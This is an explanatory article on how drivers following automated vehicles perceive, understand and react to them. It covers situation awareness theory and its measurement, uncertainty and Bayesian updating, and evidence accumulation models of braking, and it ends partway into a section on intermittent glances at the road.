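# Situation awareness and uncertainty in drivers who follow automated vehicles

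## The driver behind an automated vehicle

In an automated vehicle, an automated driving system does all the driving for at least part of a trip. People still drive most of the cars around it. The person directly behind, called the following driver, has to keep a safe distance but can see very little of what the system is doing. Human factors researchers, who study how people perceive and act around machines, have begun to ask how following drivers form their judgments, how uncertainty affects their braking, and whether lights or displays on the automated vehicle would help.

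Suppose a driver is following an automated vehicle along a straight country road in daylight, at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with a gap of 30 meters. The automated vehicle begins to slow, although there is no junction or queue ahead.

The following driver can see how large the gap is, roughly how fast it is shrinking, and whether the brake lights are on or an indicator is flashing. The driver usually cannot see whether the automated driving system is on, whether it has just asked the person inside to take over, or what its sensors have detected. The automated vehicle's body may hide a dog standing in the lane, and nobody outside the vehicle can see whether a sensor has failed.

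*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) gives the example of two drivers who each see a vehicle in front slow down. One takes it for a slow vehicle and adjusts speed. The other takes it for the start of a traffic jam, brakes hard and warns the cars behind. The drivers differ in their situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Both perceived the same thing but understood it differently.

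### Levels 3 and 4 as they look from behind

SAE International publishes the most widely used scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (a person does everything) to Level 5 (the system can drive anywhere). At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, but the human driver must keep watching the road. From Level 3 upward, the system also monitors the road, and ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. The document assigns the level to the feature that is engaged, so a car with a Level 3 feature is a Level 3 vehicle only while that feature is running. A following driver therefore can't determine from the car's model alone whether the person or the system is driving.

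A Level 3 system needs a person inside who is ready to take over when it reaches its limits, while a Level 4 system must cope by itself within the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. An older edition of the SAE scale, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), gives an example of each. A Level 3 system driving through a freeway jam meets a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts its user to take over, and the user steers around the wreck. A Level 4 vehicle in a city center has a system failure, switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. To a driver behind, the Level 3 case might look like ordinary driving throughout.

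A request to intervene is an automated vehicle's call for its user to take over. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator that issued the request 10 seconds before the automated system reached a limit, either a curve with a radius under 230 meters or fog that cut visibility below 40 meters. A recorded voice from a speaker inside the car told the user to take over. Such requests are normally given inside the car, so a driver behind would have had no sign of the request.

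If the user does not respond, or there is no user to ask, the vehicle may bring itself to a safe stop, called a minimal risk maneuver. On the SAE scale, Level 4 systems must be capable of this maneuver and Level 3 systems need not be, although Japan requires it of Level 3 cars. Karakaya describes the timetable that United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets for systems that correspond roughly to Level 3. The warning to the user must grow more insistent within 4 seconds of the request. The maneuver starts no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, unless the system or the vehicle has failed severely. The vehicle then brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared. If it brakes at that rate from the 10-second mark, a vehicle traveling at 60 km/h stops about 14 seconds after the request, and one traveling at 130 km/h stops after about 19 seconds.

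The beginning of this timetable is the difficult part for the following driver. For the first ten seconds, the automated vehicle can keep driving as before while the warning sounds inside it. It then brakes, possibly on a clear road, and may stop in its lane instead of pulling over.

A fault can also make an automated vehicle slow down without stopping. Karakaya summarizes a white paper for eleven companies in which Wood and colleagues (2019) describe a motorway system that normally drives at up to 130 km/h and drops to 80 km/h when it loses some capabilities. A driver behind would see an apparently sound car slow by up to 50 km/h for no visible reason.

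### Where drivers meet these vehicles in late 2026

Most people are more likely to encounter a driverless taxi in a city than any other automated vehicle. Alphabet's Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, which brought its service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It opened in Las Vegas within the next two weeks, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026). *機器人計程車全球競速* (吳, 2026), a Chinese-language industry survey from June, also lists Tesla's service in Austin, Dallas and Houston (where only some areas have cars with nobody at the wheel), Amazon's Zoox in Las Vegas, and Baidu's Apollo Go in more than ten Chinese cities and in Dubai.

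Speeds are fairly low on city streets, but automated vehicles are also moving onto freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a company notice dated August 4, announced driverless tests on Dallas freeways as the last step before offering freeway rides to the public there.

Private cars with Level 3 systems are much rarer, and German makers have been pulling back from Level 3. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW judged, as Mercedes-Benz had, that the technology was expensive and usable in too few situations. BMW's system had worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Chinese makers, by contrast, are moving ahead with Level 3. On December 3, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that BYD had already put several test vehicles on the road under its new permit, and other people will be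 driving behind them.

### Headway and time to collision

Two measures describe how much room the following driver has. Time headway is the time the following car needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead at its present speed:

time headway = gap ÷ speed of the following car

In the country-road case this is 30 m ÷ 20 m/s, or 1.5 seconds. At 120 km/h the same 1.5 seconds takes up 50 meters. (Traffic engineers often measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of the leading vehicle.)

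Headway equals the longest time a following driver can take to react without hitting the vehicle ahead, provided both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard. Both then need the same braking distance, so the following car covers extra ground only before its driver reacts. With 1.5 seconds of headway, the driver has up to 1.5 seconds to notice the braking, wonder about it and move a foot to the pedal. A driver who takes longer, or brakes more gently, needs a bigger gap.

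Time to collision is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds and directions:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

When the automated vehicle has slowed to 15 m/s and the following car is still traveling at 20 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s. If the gap at that moment is 30 meters, time to collision is 6 seconds. When both cars travel at the same speed, there is no finite time to collision, however small the gap, so researchers also report headway.

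Six seconds sounds comfortable, but the figure assumes that the automated vehicle has finished slowing. If it is still braking, the better measure is enhanced time to collision, which Karakaya takes from an ISO standard and which includes acceleration. For a following car at constant speed, with gap *d*, closing speed *c* and a leading vehicle that brakes at rate *a*, it comes to:

time = (√(*c*² + 2*ad*) − *c*) ÷ *a*

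With the same initial gap of 30 meters and closing speed of 5 m/s, gentle braking by the automated vehicle at 1 m/s² leaves the following driver 4.2 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the maximum for a minimal risk maneuver under the UN rule, leaves 2.8 seconds. The time available depends on what the automated vehicle does next, which the following driver has to guess.

### Four channels of information

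The oldest source for that guess is the vehicle's own motion. Movement cues (also called dHMI, for "dynamic human-machine interface") are whatever other road users read from a vehicle's speed, braking and position. They need no new equipment, and every driver already uses them. It is hard to decide what kind of braking gives the driver behind a clear message, because much of the research asked passengers or pedestrians instead. *Promoting trust in HAVs of following manual drivers* (Hub, Hess and colleagues, 2023) reviewed this work. Passengers had found steady braking at 1.35 m/s² pleasant and well timed, and pedestrians at crosswalks had preferred a gentle 1 m/s² to a later, harder 2 m/s². Neither group had judged the braking from a car following 30 meters behind at 72 km/h, and Hub and colleagues concluded that no clear statement was yet possible about how an automated vehicle should brake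 when it stops in traffic.

Conventional lights are the brake lights, indicators and hazard warning lights that every car has. Drivers know them well, but each can mean several things. A brake light normally shows that a vehicle is braking, but not why or for how long. An indicator can announce a turn, a lane change or, at least in Germany, a stop at the roadside. German law requires automated vehicles to use hazard lights once they have stopped at the end of a minimal risk maneuver. When Hub and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear how the vehicle should signal the maneuver itself, which is when the following driver has to act.

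External interfaces (eHMI) are lights, symbols, texts or displays added to the outside of a vehicle to inform other road users. Designs include a band of LEDs around the whole body and a warning sign on a rear display. The simplest is a marker light, usually cyan or turquoise, which shows only that the automated driving system is on. Hub and colleagues also count indicators and similar signals as external interfaces. This section treats them separately because drivers already know what a brake light means but would have to learn the meaning of an LED band. For external interfaces, too, Hub and colleagues found little research on road users behind the vehicle; much of what they cite concerns pedestrians.

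The remaining channel is a message inside the following car. The automated vehicle or a roadside transmitter could signal by radio that the vehicle is stopping, and a screen or voice in the car behind could tell the driver. The driver would not have to spot a small lamp in sunlight, but the car would need a receiver, and Hub and colleagues point out that drivers of unconnected cars will need the information as well.

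### Four things the driver may not know

The information worth sending through any of these channels depends on what the following driver doesn't know. The driver may not know that the vehicle ahead is automated. A rotating roof sensor makes an automated taxi easy to recognize, but a private car in Level 3 mode may look like every other car of its make. Knowing that a computer is driving may not help on its own, because the following driver still needs some idea of how that computer tends to drive.

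The driver may not know what the automated vehicle is about to do (its intention). It might slow slightly and continue, stop in the lane, pull over or change lanes. Easing off the accelerator is enough if the vehicle only slows slightly, but dangerously little if it stops. Steering past may be sensible if the vehicle is pulling over to the right, but a bad mistake if it is about to move left.

The following driver may also not know whether the automated vehicle is driving normally, asking its user to take over, or failing. Hub and colleagues argue that following drivers should be able to tell a planned stop from an unplanned one, since a planned stop at the curb could mean that people will soon be crossing the street. The vehicle's condition still matters after the user takes over. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies that Karakaya cites, users took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their first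 deliberate action, with means in individual tests ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Matsuo and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that drivers then need another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control. During that time the user may drive rather badly, though a marker light would already be off.

The following driver may also be uncertain about the cause of the automated vehicle's behavior, which can be an event or a system state. The vehicle may have detected a real obstacle that the following driver cannot see, or reacted to one that does not exist. It may have lost a sensor or its data connection, or reached the edge of the area in which it can drive. A real obstacle is also a hazard for the following car, and pulling out to pass could be the worst response, whereas a false detection endangers the following driver only through the braking it triggers. Even the person inside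 the automated vehicle can mistake the cause. Matsuo and colleagues describe a case in which a sharp curve triggers a request to intervene in thin fog, and the user may blame the fog. The following driver sees the same curve and fog but does not know that the vehicle has issued a request.

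## What it means to be aware of the vehicle ahead

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gives the definition of situation awareness that most researchers still use. It has three parts: perception within some span of time and space, comprehension, and projection into the near future. Endsley numbered these parts Levels 1 to 3, but using their names avoids confusion with the unrelated SAE levels of driving automation.

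Suppose the automated vehicle on the country road is slowing because of a fault. The following driver perceives that the brake lights have come on, the right indicator is flashing and the gap is shrinking. Comprehension means combining these cues with the fact that the road is empty and concluding that the vehicle is pulling over because something is wrong with it. Projection means predicting that the vehicle will not fit on the narrow shoulder and will stop with its left half blocking the lane. A driver who predicts this can slow early and check for oncoming traffic, while one who has only seen the brake lights knows to brake but not to expect an obstacle.

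People do not always go through the levels in order. When they cannot find the information they need, or have no time to look for it, they may rely on assumptions and past experience, as Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* explains. A driver who has watched automated taxis drop off passengers all week may assume, before looking for an indicator, that the one ahead is doing the same.

Endsley used "situation awareness" only for the state of knowledge, and called the process of reaching it "situation assessment". Attention and working memory limit what a driver can know. If the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing at 5 m/s, it shrinks by 5 meters during a one-second look in the mirror, and for that second the driver has only a memory of what the vehicle was doing.

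The driver's response then changes the situation, which gives the driver something new to perceive. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes this as a feedback loop. For example, a following driver who eases off the accelerator before knowing why the vehicle ahead is slowing gains time to find out.

### Two stops at the curb

Two automated taxis on similar city streets indicate right, brake at the same gentle rate and stop at the same distance from the curb. One has reached its passenger's destination, while the other has carried out a minimal risk maneuver because a sensor failed. In both cases, the driver behind assumes that somebody is getting out.

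Both drivers have perceived everything visible and could describe the lights, the braking and the final position equally well. The driver behind the failed taxi has made an error of comprehension by misunderstanding why it stopped. This leads to an error of projection, because the driver expects the taxi to leave within a minute, when it may stay until somebody comes to fetch it.

In both cases, the driver should first slow down and keep clear. If the taxi is dropping off a passenger, the driver should then leave room for an opening door, watch for a passenger who may cross the street, and expect the taxi to pull out again. Waiting a few seconds is sensible. If the taxi has failed, waiting achieves nothing, so the driver should look for a safe gap and go around. The driver should leave plenty of space when passing, because if the taxi moved again, it might not detect the car without its lost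 sensor.

Endsley also drew up a taxonomy that classifies awareness errors by their origin, which *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces. It gives a slightly different answer for the failed taxi. If nothing on the outside of the taxi shows the fault, the error is one of perception, under "data was not available". If the driver sees the taxi's hazard lights but thinks it is only stopping briefly, the error is one of comprehension, because the driver has used the wrong mental model or relied too heavily on a default. The driver's mistaken belief is the same in both cases, but the first taxi needs a signal, while the second needs a clearer signal or drivers who have learned what the existing one means.

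The taxonomy also lists over-projection of current trends, an error that is easy to make on a faster road. A driver makes this error by assuming that a time to collision of six seconds means a collision is six seconds away, even though the automated vehicle is still braking.

The definition accounts less well for lucky guesses and uncertainty. A driver who assumes that every stopped taxi has broken down will be right about the one that has, and will appear fully aware. A driver who thinks a stopped taxi is probably dropping someone off but may have a fault is better prepared than one who is certain it is a drop-off. The three levels provide no obvious way to score that difference, which concerns how people update their beliefs.

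### Mental models, trust and mode awareness

A mental model is a person's general knowledge of how a kind of thing works, which lasts from one trip to the next. A driver's situation awareness concerns the particular vehicle ahead at the current moment. *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI* (Liu and Hirayama, 2023) describes situation awareness as the current instance of a mental model. Its experiment shows how the two connect, though the participants were pedestrians, not following drivers.

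In a study by Liu and Hirayama, 32 people repeatedly crossed in front of a car in an underground parking lot. In most trials, mirror film hid the driver so that the car appeared driverless. In some trials, a windshield display lit up once the car had stopped, showing a Japanese message meaning "not moving". Liu and Hirayama chose the wording partly because it was vague and a pedestrian might think the car had broken down. After receiving a written explanation and a demonstration of when the message appears and what its blinking means, participants found the car's intention easier to understand and its behavior easier to predict.

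The car and the message had not changed, so the improvement probably came from what participants knew about them. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone received the explanation after 15 crossings, five of them with the display. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they had understood correctly.

Liu and Hirayama asked about trust in a separate question. Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and it can be high when awareness is poor. A following driver may trust automated taxis completely and still not know why the one ahead is stopping. Trust may also affect how closely that driver follows.

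Much of the research on situation awareness and automated driving concerns the person inside the automated vehicle, who must know whether the system is on and what they must do as its user. Human factors researchers call this mode awareness. A following driver in an ordinary car has no automated mode of their own to track, and the mode of the vehicle ahead is only part of what they need to know.

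### How researchers measure awareness

In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers interrupt a simulated drive by blanking the screens and ask participants what was happening. Researchers studying following drivers might ask whether the indicator was flashing, why the vehicle ahead was slowing and where it would be in five seconds, with one question for each level of situation awareness. They can mark the answers because the simulator contains the true state of every vehicle.

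*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) notes that SAGAT is often criticized for sampling awareness only intermittently and relying heavily on memory. A driver may ease off the accelerator because the gap is shrinking, yet be unable to report that the gap was shrinking a moment later. Asking about the cause of a stop will also lead some participants to think about the cause for the first time. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies in which blanking the screens did not disrupt the task.

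In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers question drivers while they drive with the road in view, which removes most of the burden on memory. They record both the speed and the accuracy of the answers, because a driver who already knows the answer should respond sooner than one who has to look. But a slow answer may only mean that the driver was busy, and a question about the indicator prompts the driver to look at it. In close following, the question could also distract the driver at the wrong moment.

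Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. After a drive, participants score how well they understood the situation, often on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). The driver behind the failed taxi would give a high score because they were quite sure that a passenger was getting out. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, found that such ratings mostly agree poorly with answers to direct questions. They may instead reflect confidence and workload, and people whose task went well tend to rate their awareness higher.

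Eye tracking runs continuously without interrupting the drive. It shows where a driver looked, so it mainly measures perception. Both drivers at the curb could have looked at the same indicator for the same half second and understood it differently. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed whether such bodily measures can stand in for direct ones, and considered it unclear which were suitable.

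Researchers can also infer awareness from behavior, such as when the driver brakes or how much headway remains. Safety depends on behavior, but behavior is an unreliable guide to what the driver knows, because a driver may brake at the right moment for the wrong reason, or understand the situation and still brake too late. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, supports Endsley's concept and insists on distinguishing awareness from choice and action.

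*Measuring Situation Awareness* identified 38 tools, only six of which had been used with drivers. The review found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and recommended it as current best practice, despite the practical difficulties of using it. For a following driver, the most informative design would probably combine SAGAT questions about cause and intention with a record of braking, to show whether drivers who understood the situation also responded better.

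### How long awareness takes to form

Lu, Coster and de Winter, at Delft University of Technology, used a method similar to SAGAT to measure how quickly people build up a picture of traffic. They were interested in drivers who have to take over from an automated system, and Lu's thesis reports the experiment in full. Thirty-four people aged 20 to 31 watched animated clips on a monitor. The clips showed the view from the middle lane of a three-lane highway, including the mirrors, with four or six other cars around them. Each person saw 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds.

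After each clip, participants recreated its last moment by placing cars on a top-down view. They also marked whether each car was slower than their own, faster, or moving at the same speed. The researchers compared these reconstructions with the real positions and speeds. As a check, they divided participants into two groups whose clips ended at the same instant but started at different times, so only the viewing time differed.

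| What participants had to judge | Point after which longer clips brought no clear gain |
|---|---|
| Sideways position, which mostly means the lane | 3 seconds |
| Number of cars | 7 seconds |
| Overall position of the cars | 12 seconds |
| Speed relative to their own car | None found; still improving at 20 seconds |

Relative speed took longest because people have to work it out from changes in the scene, and they must find the cars before they can track them. The eye-tracking data fit this account. Between the second and fourth seconds, participants divided their gaze about equally between the mirrors and the road ahead. Later they looked more at the road and glanced less often at the mirrors.

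The experiment was also a small test of other measures of awareness. Participants who said they had too little time or found the task hard did not score significantly worse. How often people looked at the mirrors did not predict their scores either, although only 21 participants had usable gaze data. Participants who drove more often in daily life placed the cars more accurately and judged speeds better.

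These results do not show that a following driver needs 20 seconds to notice that the vehicle ahead is slowing, because participants began each clip knowing nothing about the traffic, whereas a following driver has normally been watching the same vehicle for some time. The speed differences were also small, at most 2.5 m/s. An automated vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² creates a difference of that size in about 0.6 seconds, and one that brakes at 1 m/s² does so in 2.5 seconds. The results apply more directly to a following driver who looks up from a navigation screen. Such a driver will quickly find the automated vehicle and its lane, but may take longer to judge how fast the gap is closing, which is necessary for projection.

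The clips did not test comprehension. Every car kept a constant speed and stayed in its lane, so there was no event to explain, and nobody had to act. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly measured perception, and that the speed judgments measured projection only indirectly. They add that their participants came from an engineering university and probably had better spatial skills than most people.

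A follow-up study in the same thesis is closer to the situation of a driver following another vehicle. Some of its clips, again 1 to 20 seconds long, ended with a car ahead slowing to a standstill in the viewer's lane. The 32 participants first chose what to do (nothing, brake, or swerve left or right) and then rebuilt the scene. The stopping car generally made no difference to how well they rebuilt it, except in the one-second clips, where it kept people from checking the rear-view mirror. A following driver who swerved around a stopping vehicle after such a brief look could miss a car coming up from behind.

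Even with nine seconds of viewing, participants made the right choice in only 75% of the hazardous scenes, although they had learned about as much of the layout as people did in scenes without a hazard. This supports Wickens's distinction between awareness and choice.

### Objections to the concept

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a "folk model", a commonsense label that passes for a theory. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarize the criticism that the concept is circular, because it attributes an error to a lack of awareness and then uses the error as evidence of that lack. If a driver runs into the back of a stopping automated vehicle, an investigator can always write that the driver "lost situation awareness", but this adds nothing to the fact of the crash.

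Dekker also associated the term with a habit of blaming individuals and ignoring the systems around them. This concern applies to following drivers, because people readily blame the driver behind for a rear-end collision. A report that the driver lost awareness could omit that the vehicle ahead showed no sign that it had a fault.

According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, Endsley replied that situation awareness is a distinct concept with a theory behind it, that it helps engineers find flaws in a design, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. The answer to the charge of circularity depends on measurement. If researchers stop the simulation before the driver has to brake and ask why the vehicle ahead is slowing, they learn what the driver understood without knowing how the episode would have ended. Awareness and performance are then measured separately, and the link between them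 could turn out to be weak.

Researchers disagree about how strongly awareness is linked to performance. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, and the mean correlation was 0.46. They object that Bakdash's group ignored how particular aspects of awareness relate to particular aspects of performance. Bakdash's group had argued in 2020 that selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates the average effect. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies by other researchers, found a moderate positive association.

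Squaring the two correlations shows that awareness is associated with about 7% of the variation in performance using the lower correlation and 21% using the higher. These shares are not negligible, but most of the variation is related to other factors, such as reaction time, workload and skill. An external display that helps following drivers understand why a vehicle is stopping may therefore do little to improve their braking, and an experiment that measures only understanding cannot show whether it does.

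A different objection concerns where awareness is located. According to *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, psychologists usually place it in people's heads, engineers in the displays and objects that people use, and systems researchers in the interaction between the two. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton defend the systems view, which they call "distributed situation awareness", and want to study all the people and equipment in a system together. For the failed taxi at the curb, that would include the taxi's computer, which has registered the lost sensor; its exterior lights; a passenger who may have heard an announcement; and the driver behind.

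In *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that critics had misread the model. Endsley argued that a computer or display can hold data about a situation but is not aware of it, and that a decision-maker's awareness includes only information that has reached them. A fault registered by the automated vehicle ahead therefore does not help the following driver until something makes it visible.

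*State-Of-Science*, a review of the competing models, suggests choosing the model to suit the problem. Following an automated vehicle raises some problems that concern only the driver and others that also involve the vehicle ahead. SAGAT-style questions can establish whether the driver behind the failed taxi understood the stop. To find out why the driver misunderstood, an investigator would also have to examine the taxi. Its computer might have recorded the fault several seconds before the taxi stopped, while its exterior lights worked exactly as they would for a drop-off.

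## How uncertainty changes a following driver's response

The three levels of situation awareness do not distinguish a driver who is certain from one who is uncertain, meaning that their belief is spread over several possibilities. For example, one driver may be certain that a stopped taxi is dropping somebody off, while another thinks there is an 80% chance of that and a 20% chance that the taxi has a fault.

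A driver can be sure about one aspect of an automated vehicle but not another. A driver who sees a fault symbol on a rear display may know the vehicle's condition but not its intention, since a faulty vehicle may stop in the lane or continue to the shoulder. When a taxi signals and drifts toward the curb, its intention is clear but the cause may not be. Intention affects braking most directly, because the gap depends on what the vehicle does next. Condition and cause matter mostly as clues to that next move or to a hazard farther up the road.

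Risk, surprise and distrust are related to uncertainty but can occur without it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A driver who is 15 meters behind a vehicle and knows it will brake hard is at high risk but not uncertain. At walking pace and 100 meters back, a driver may have no idea what the vehicle is doing and still be in no danger. Surprise is a mismatch between what a driver expected and what happens at a particular moment, whereas a driver can stay uncertain for miles without being surprised. A driver can also distrust automated taxis while being quite certain how they will behave.

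Questionnaires record felt doubt, which is the driver's own sense of being unsure. Felt doubt may not match the uncertainty in the beliefs that guide the driver's actions. For example, a driver can report no doubt while holding a foot over the brake pedal.

### A warning light that leaves the driver unsure

To see how evidence changes a belief, suppose that 20% of an automated taxi fleet's stops are caused by faults. A warning light on the back of the taxi comes on in 90% of those stops and, by mistake, in 5% of the others. The driver behind knows these figures.

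Out of 100 stops, 20 are fault stops, and the light shows in 18 of them. It also shows in 4 of the 80 ordinary stops. The driver who sees the light is therefore looking at one of 22 stops, 18 of which are faults. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

chance of a fault, given the light = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For two possibilities with chances *p* and 1 − *p*, it comes to:

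entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The result is 0 bits for a driver who is certain and 1 bit for a driver who thinks both possibilities equally likely.

| What the driver sees | Share of stops | Chance of a fault | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not looked yet | | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| Light on | 22% | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| Light off | 78% | 0.03 | 0.17 bits |

After seeing the light, the driver goes from thinking a fault unlikely to thinking it likely, but is almost as uncertain as before. Average entropy across stops with and without the light falls to 0.28 bits, but nearly all of that reduction comes from stops in which the light stays off.

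If faults are rarer, the light makes the driver less certain. With a prior probability of 0.05, seeing the light raises the probability of a fault to 0.49 and the entropy from 0.29 bits to almost exactly 1 bit. The driver now considers a fault about as likely as not, and is better prepared for a breakdown as a result. An experiment that only asks drivers whether they felt more certain could therefore reject a useful light.

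### From evidence to the brake pedal

The warning light delivers its evidence all at once. When a vehicle ahead slows down, the evidence builds up over seconds, and the driver has to act at some point along the way. Evidence accumulation models describe this process. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and pedestrians. In a common form, a running total *D* changes over each short interval d*t* by:

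d*D* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

The drift *v* is the strength of the evidence at that moment, and the last term is random noise. The driver responds when the total reaches a boundary. A cautious driver has a high boundary, and so responds late but makes few mistakes. Many models add a fixed time for seeing and for moving the foot. When braking is the only response, the model has one boundary and predicts when the driver brakes.

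Much of a driver's evidence that they need to brake comes from looming, the growth of the leading vehicle's image on the retina as the gap closes. The image's rate of growth divided by its size is close to 1 ÷ time to collision, so a value of 0.2 per second corresponds to about five seconds. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) used this measure to study 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes that cameras had recorded in ordinary cars, trucks and buses.

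The timing analysis covered 264 of these events. In 142, the driver looked back at the road after looming had passed 0.2 per second, and all but one braked within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average. In the other 122, the driver was watching the road as looming passed that level. Two thirds of these drivers braked within the next second, 16% had braked earlier, and 18% took longer. The brake lights of the vehicle ahead explained much less about when drivers braked. They were on throughout the driver's last look at the road in 59% of the events and never came on in 7%. When they came on during that look, the driver usually braked more than a second later.

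Markkula and colleagues explain the pattern by accumulation. While the gap is closing slowly, looming is too weak to add to the total. As looming grows, it adds a little at a time, and noise strongly affects when the total reaches the boundary, so response times vary widely. Close to a collision, looming grows so fast that everyone who is looking responds quickly. For the driver on the country road, 30 meters behind the automated vehicle at 20 m/s, looming passes 0.2 per second about 1.3 seconds after the vehicle starts braking at 4 m/s², but only after 4.2 seconds if it brakes at 1 m/s².

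Brake lights and an approaching junction also add to the evidence for braking, while an indicator suggesting that the vehicle ahead is about to leave the lane subtracts from it. Markkula and colleagues report, as an anecdotal observation, that recordings in which drivers responded latest often showed a badly violated expectation, such as a slow vehicle that signaled to leave the motorway and then stopped in its lane. This is worrying for minimal risk maneuvers, because an automated vehicle that signals toward a shoulder and stops half in the lane would present the same combination.

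Markkula and colleagues did not fit an accumulation model to their recordings, so their recordings support one only indirectly. In their review, Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compared accumulation with a rule that people respond once a cue passes a fixed level. Five favored accumulation, one found a partial improvement, and one favored the fixed level. The five are not independent, because two analyze the same data and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. In one braking study, an ordinary regression predicted brake timing better than the accumulation model did.

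The evidence on brake lights is also mixed. One braking model gave them a large weight, but this improved the fit only slightly, and a closely related model gave them no weight. Brake lights and looming tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which one drivers responded to. External displays have received less attention. Only one model in the review included such a display, and it covered pedestrians waiting to cross rather than drivers. In that model, the display added a fixed amount to the evidence.

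In evidence accumulation models, uncertainty can affect a driver's response in several ways. Ambiguous cues make evidence accumulate more slowly. A driver's expectations can move the starting point closer to the response boundary, lower the boundary or change the weight of each cue. When only one response is possible, its timing alone cannot distinguish a shifted starting point from a shifted boundary. Uncertain drivers therefore do not necessarily brake later. A driver who half expects a sudden stop may need less evidence to brake than one who is sure that the road ahead is clear.

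### Why the same brake light can be surprising or not

At a red light, the driver behind expects the car ahead to brake and has often begun slowing already, but the same brake lights on an empty freeway are unexpected and need an explanation. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) build on this difference in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, which models braking as a response to accumulating surprising evidence. (Engström works at Waymo, which wants a benchmark of human response times for its automated vehicles.)

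The driver begins with a prior belief, for example that the vehicle ahead will continue at the same speed, and so expects its image to hardly grow. When the brake lights come on and the image swells, these observations no longer fit the prior belief, and the driver increasingly believes that the vehicle is braking. If the situation is urgent, the driver brakes once this new belief is strong enough. If the vehicle is far ahead, the driver can update the belief and act later.

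Researchers measure surprise in two main ways. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the driver had assigned to the observation. Bayesian surprise is how far the observation shifts the driver's beliefs, calculated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The warning light in the example above had a 22% chance of showing, so its surprisal is 2.2 bits. Its Bayesian surprise is 1.3 bits, but entropy fell by only 0.04 bits. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, likewise treat surprise as a violated expectation, which a driver can experience without becoming more certain.

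To test the idea on real events, Engström and colleagues took 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was alert and looking ahead. They marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when looming reached 0.05 radians per second, which they took as the point where the driver could be sure the gap was closing. The time between these points is the ramp-up time. A straight line through the data gave, in seconds:

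response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The correlation was moderate, at 0.55. The same line also predicted average response times in four earlier simulator studies fairly well, accounting for 62% of the variance between them. Those averages ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, so a single standard reaction time could not have captured the differences.

People had to judge by eye which brake lights were surprising. The formula also covers only emergencies that call for one sharp response, so it does not describe a driver who eases off early because the vehicle ahead seems odd. The underlying idea still fits following drivers well, because when an automated vehicle brakes for a sensor fault on a clear road, the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

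### Uncertainty grows while the driver looks away

In the 1960s, the human factors scientist John Senders and colleagues proposed in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* that drivers look at the road only intermittently. Between looks, drivers become less certain of their own position and of whether other vehicles or obstacles are present, and they look again when this uncertainty passes a threshold.

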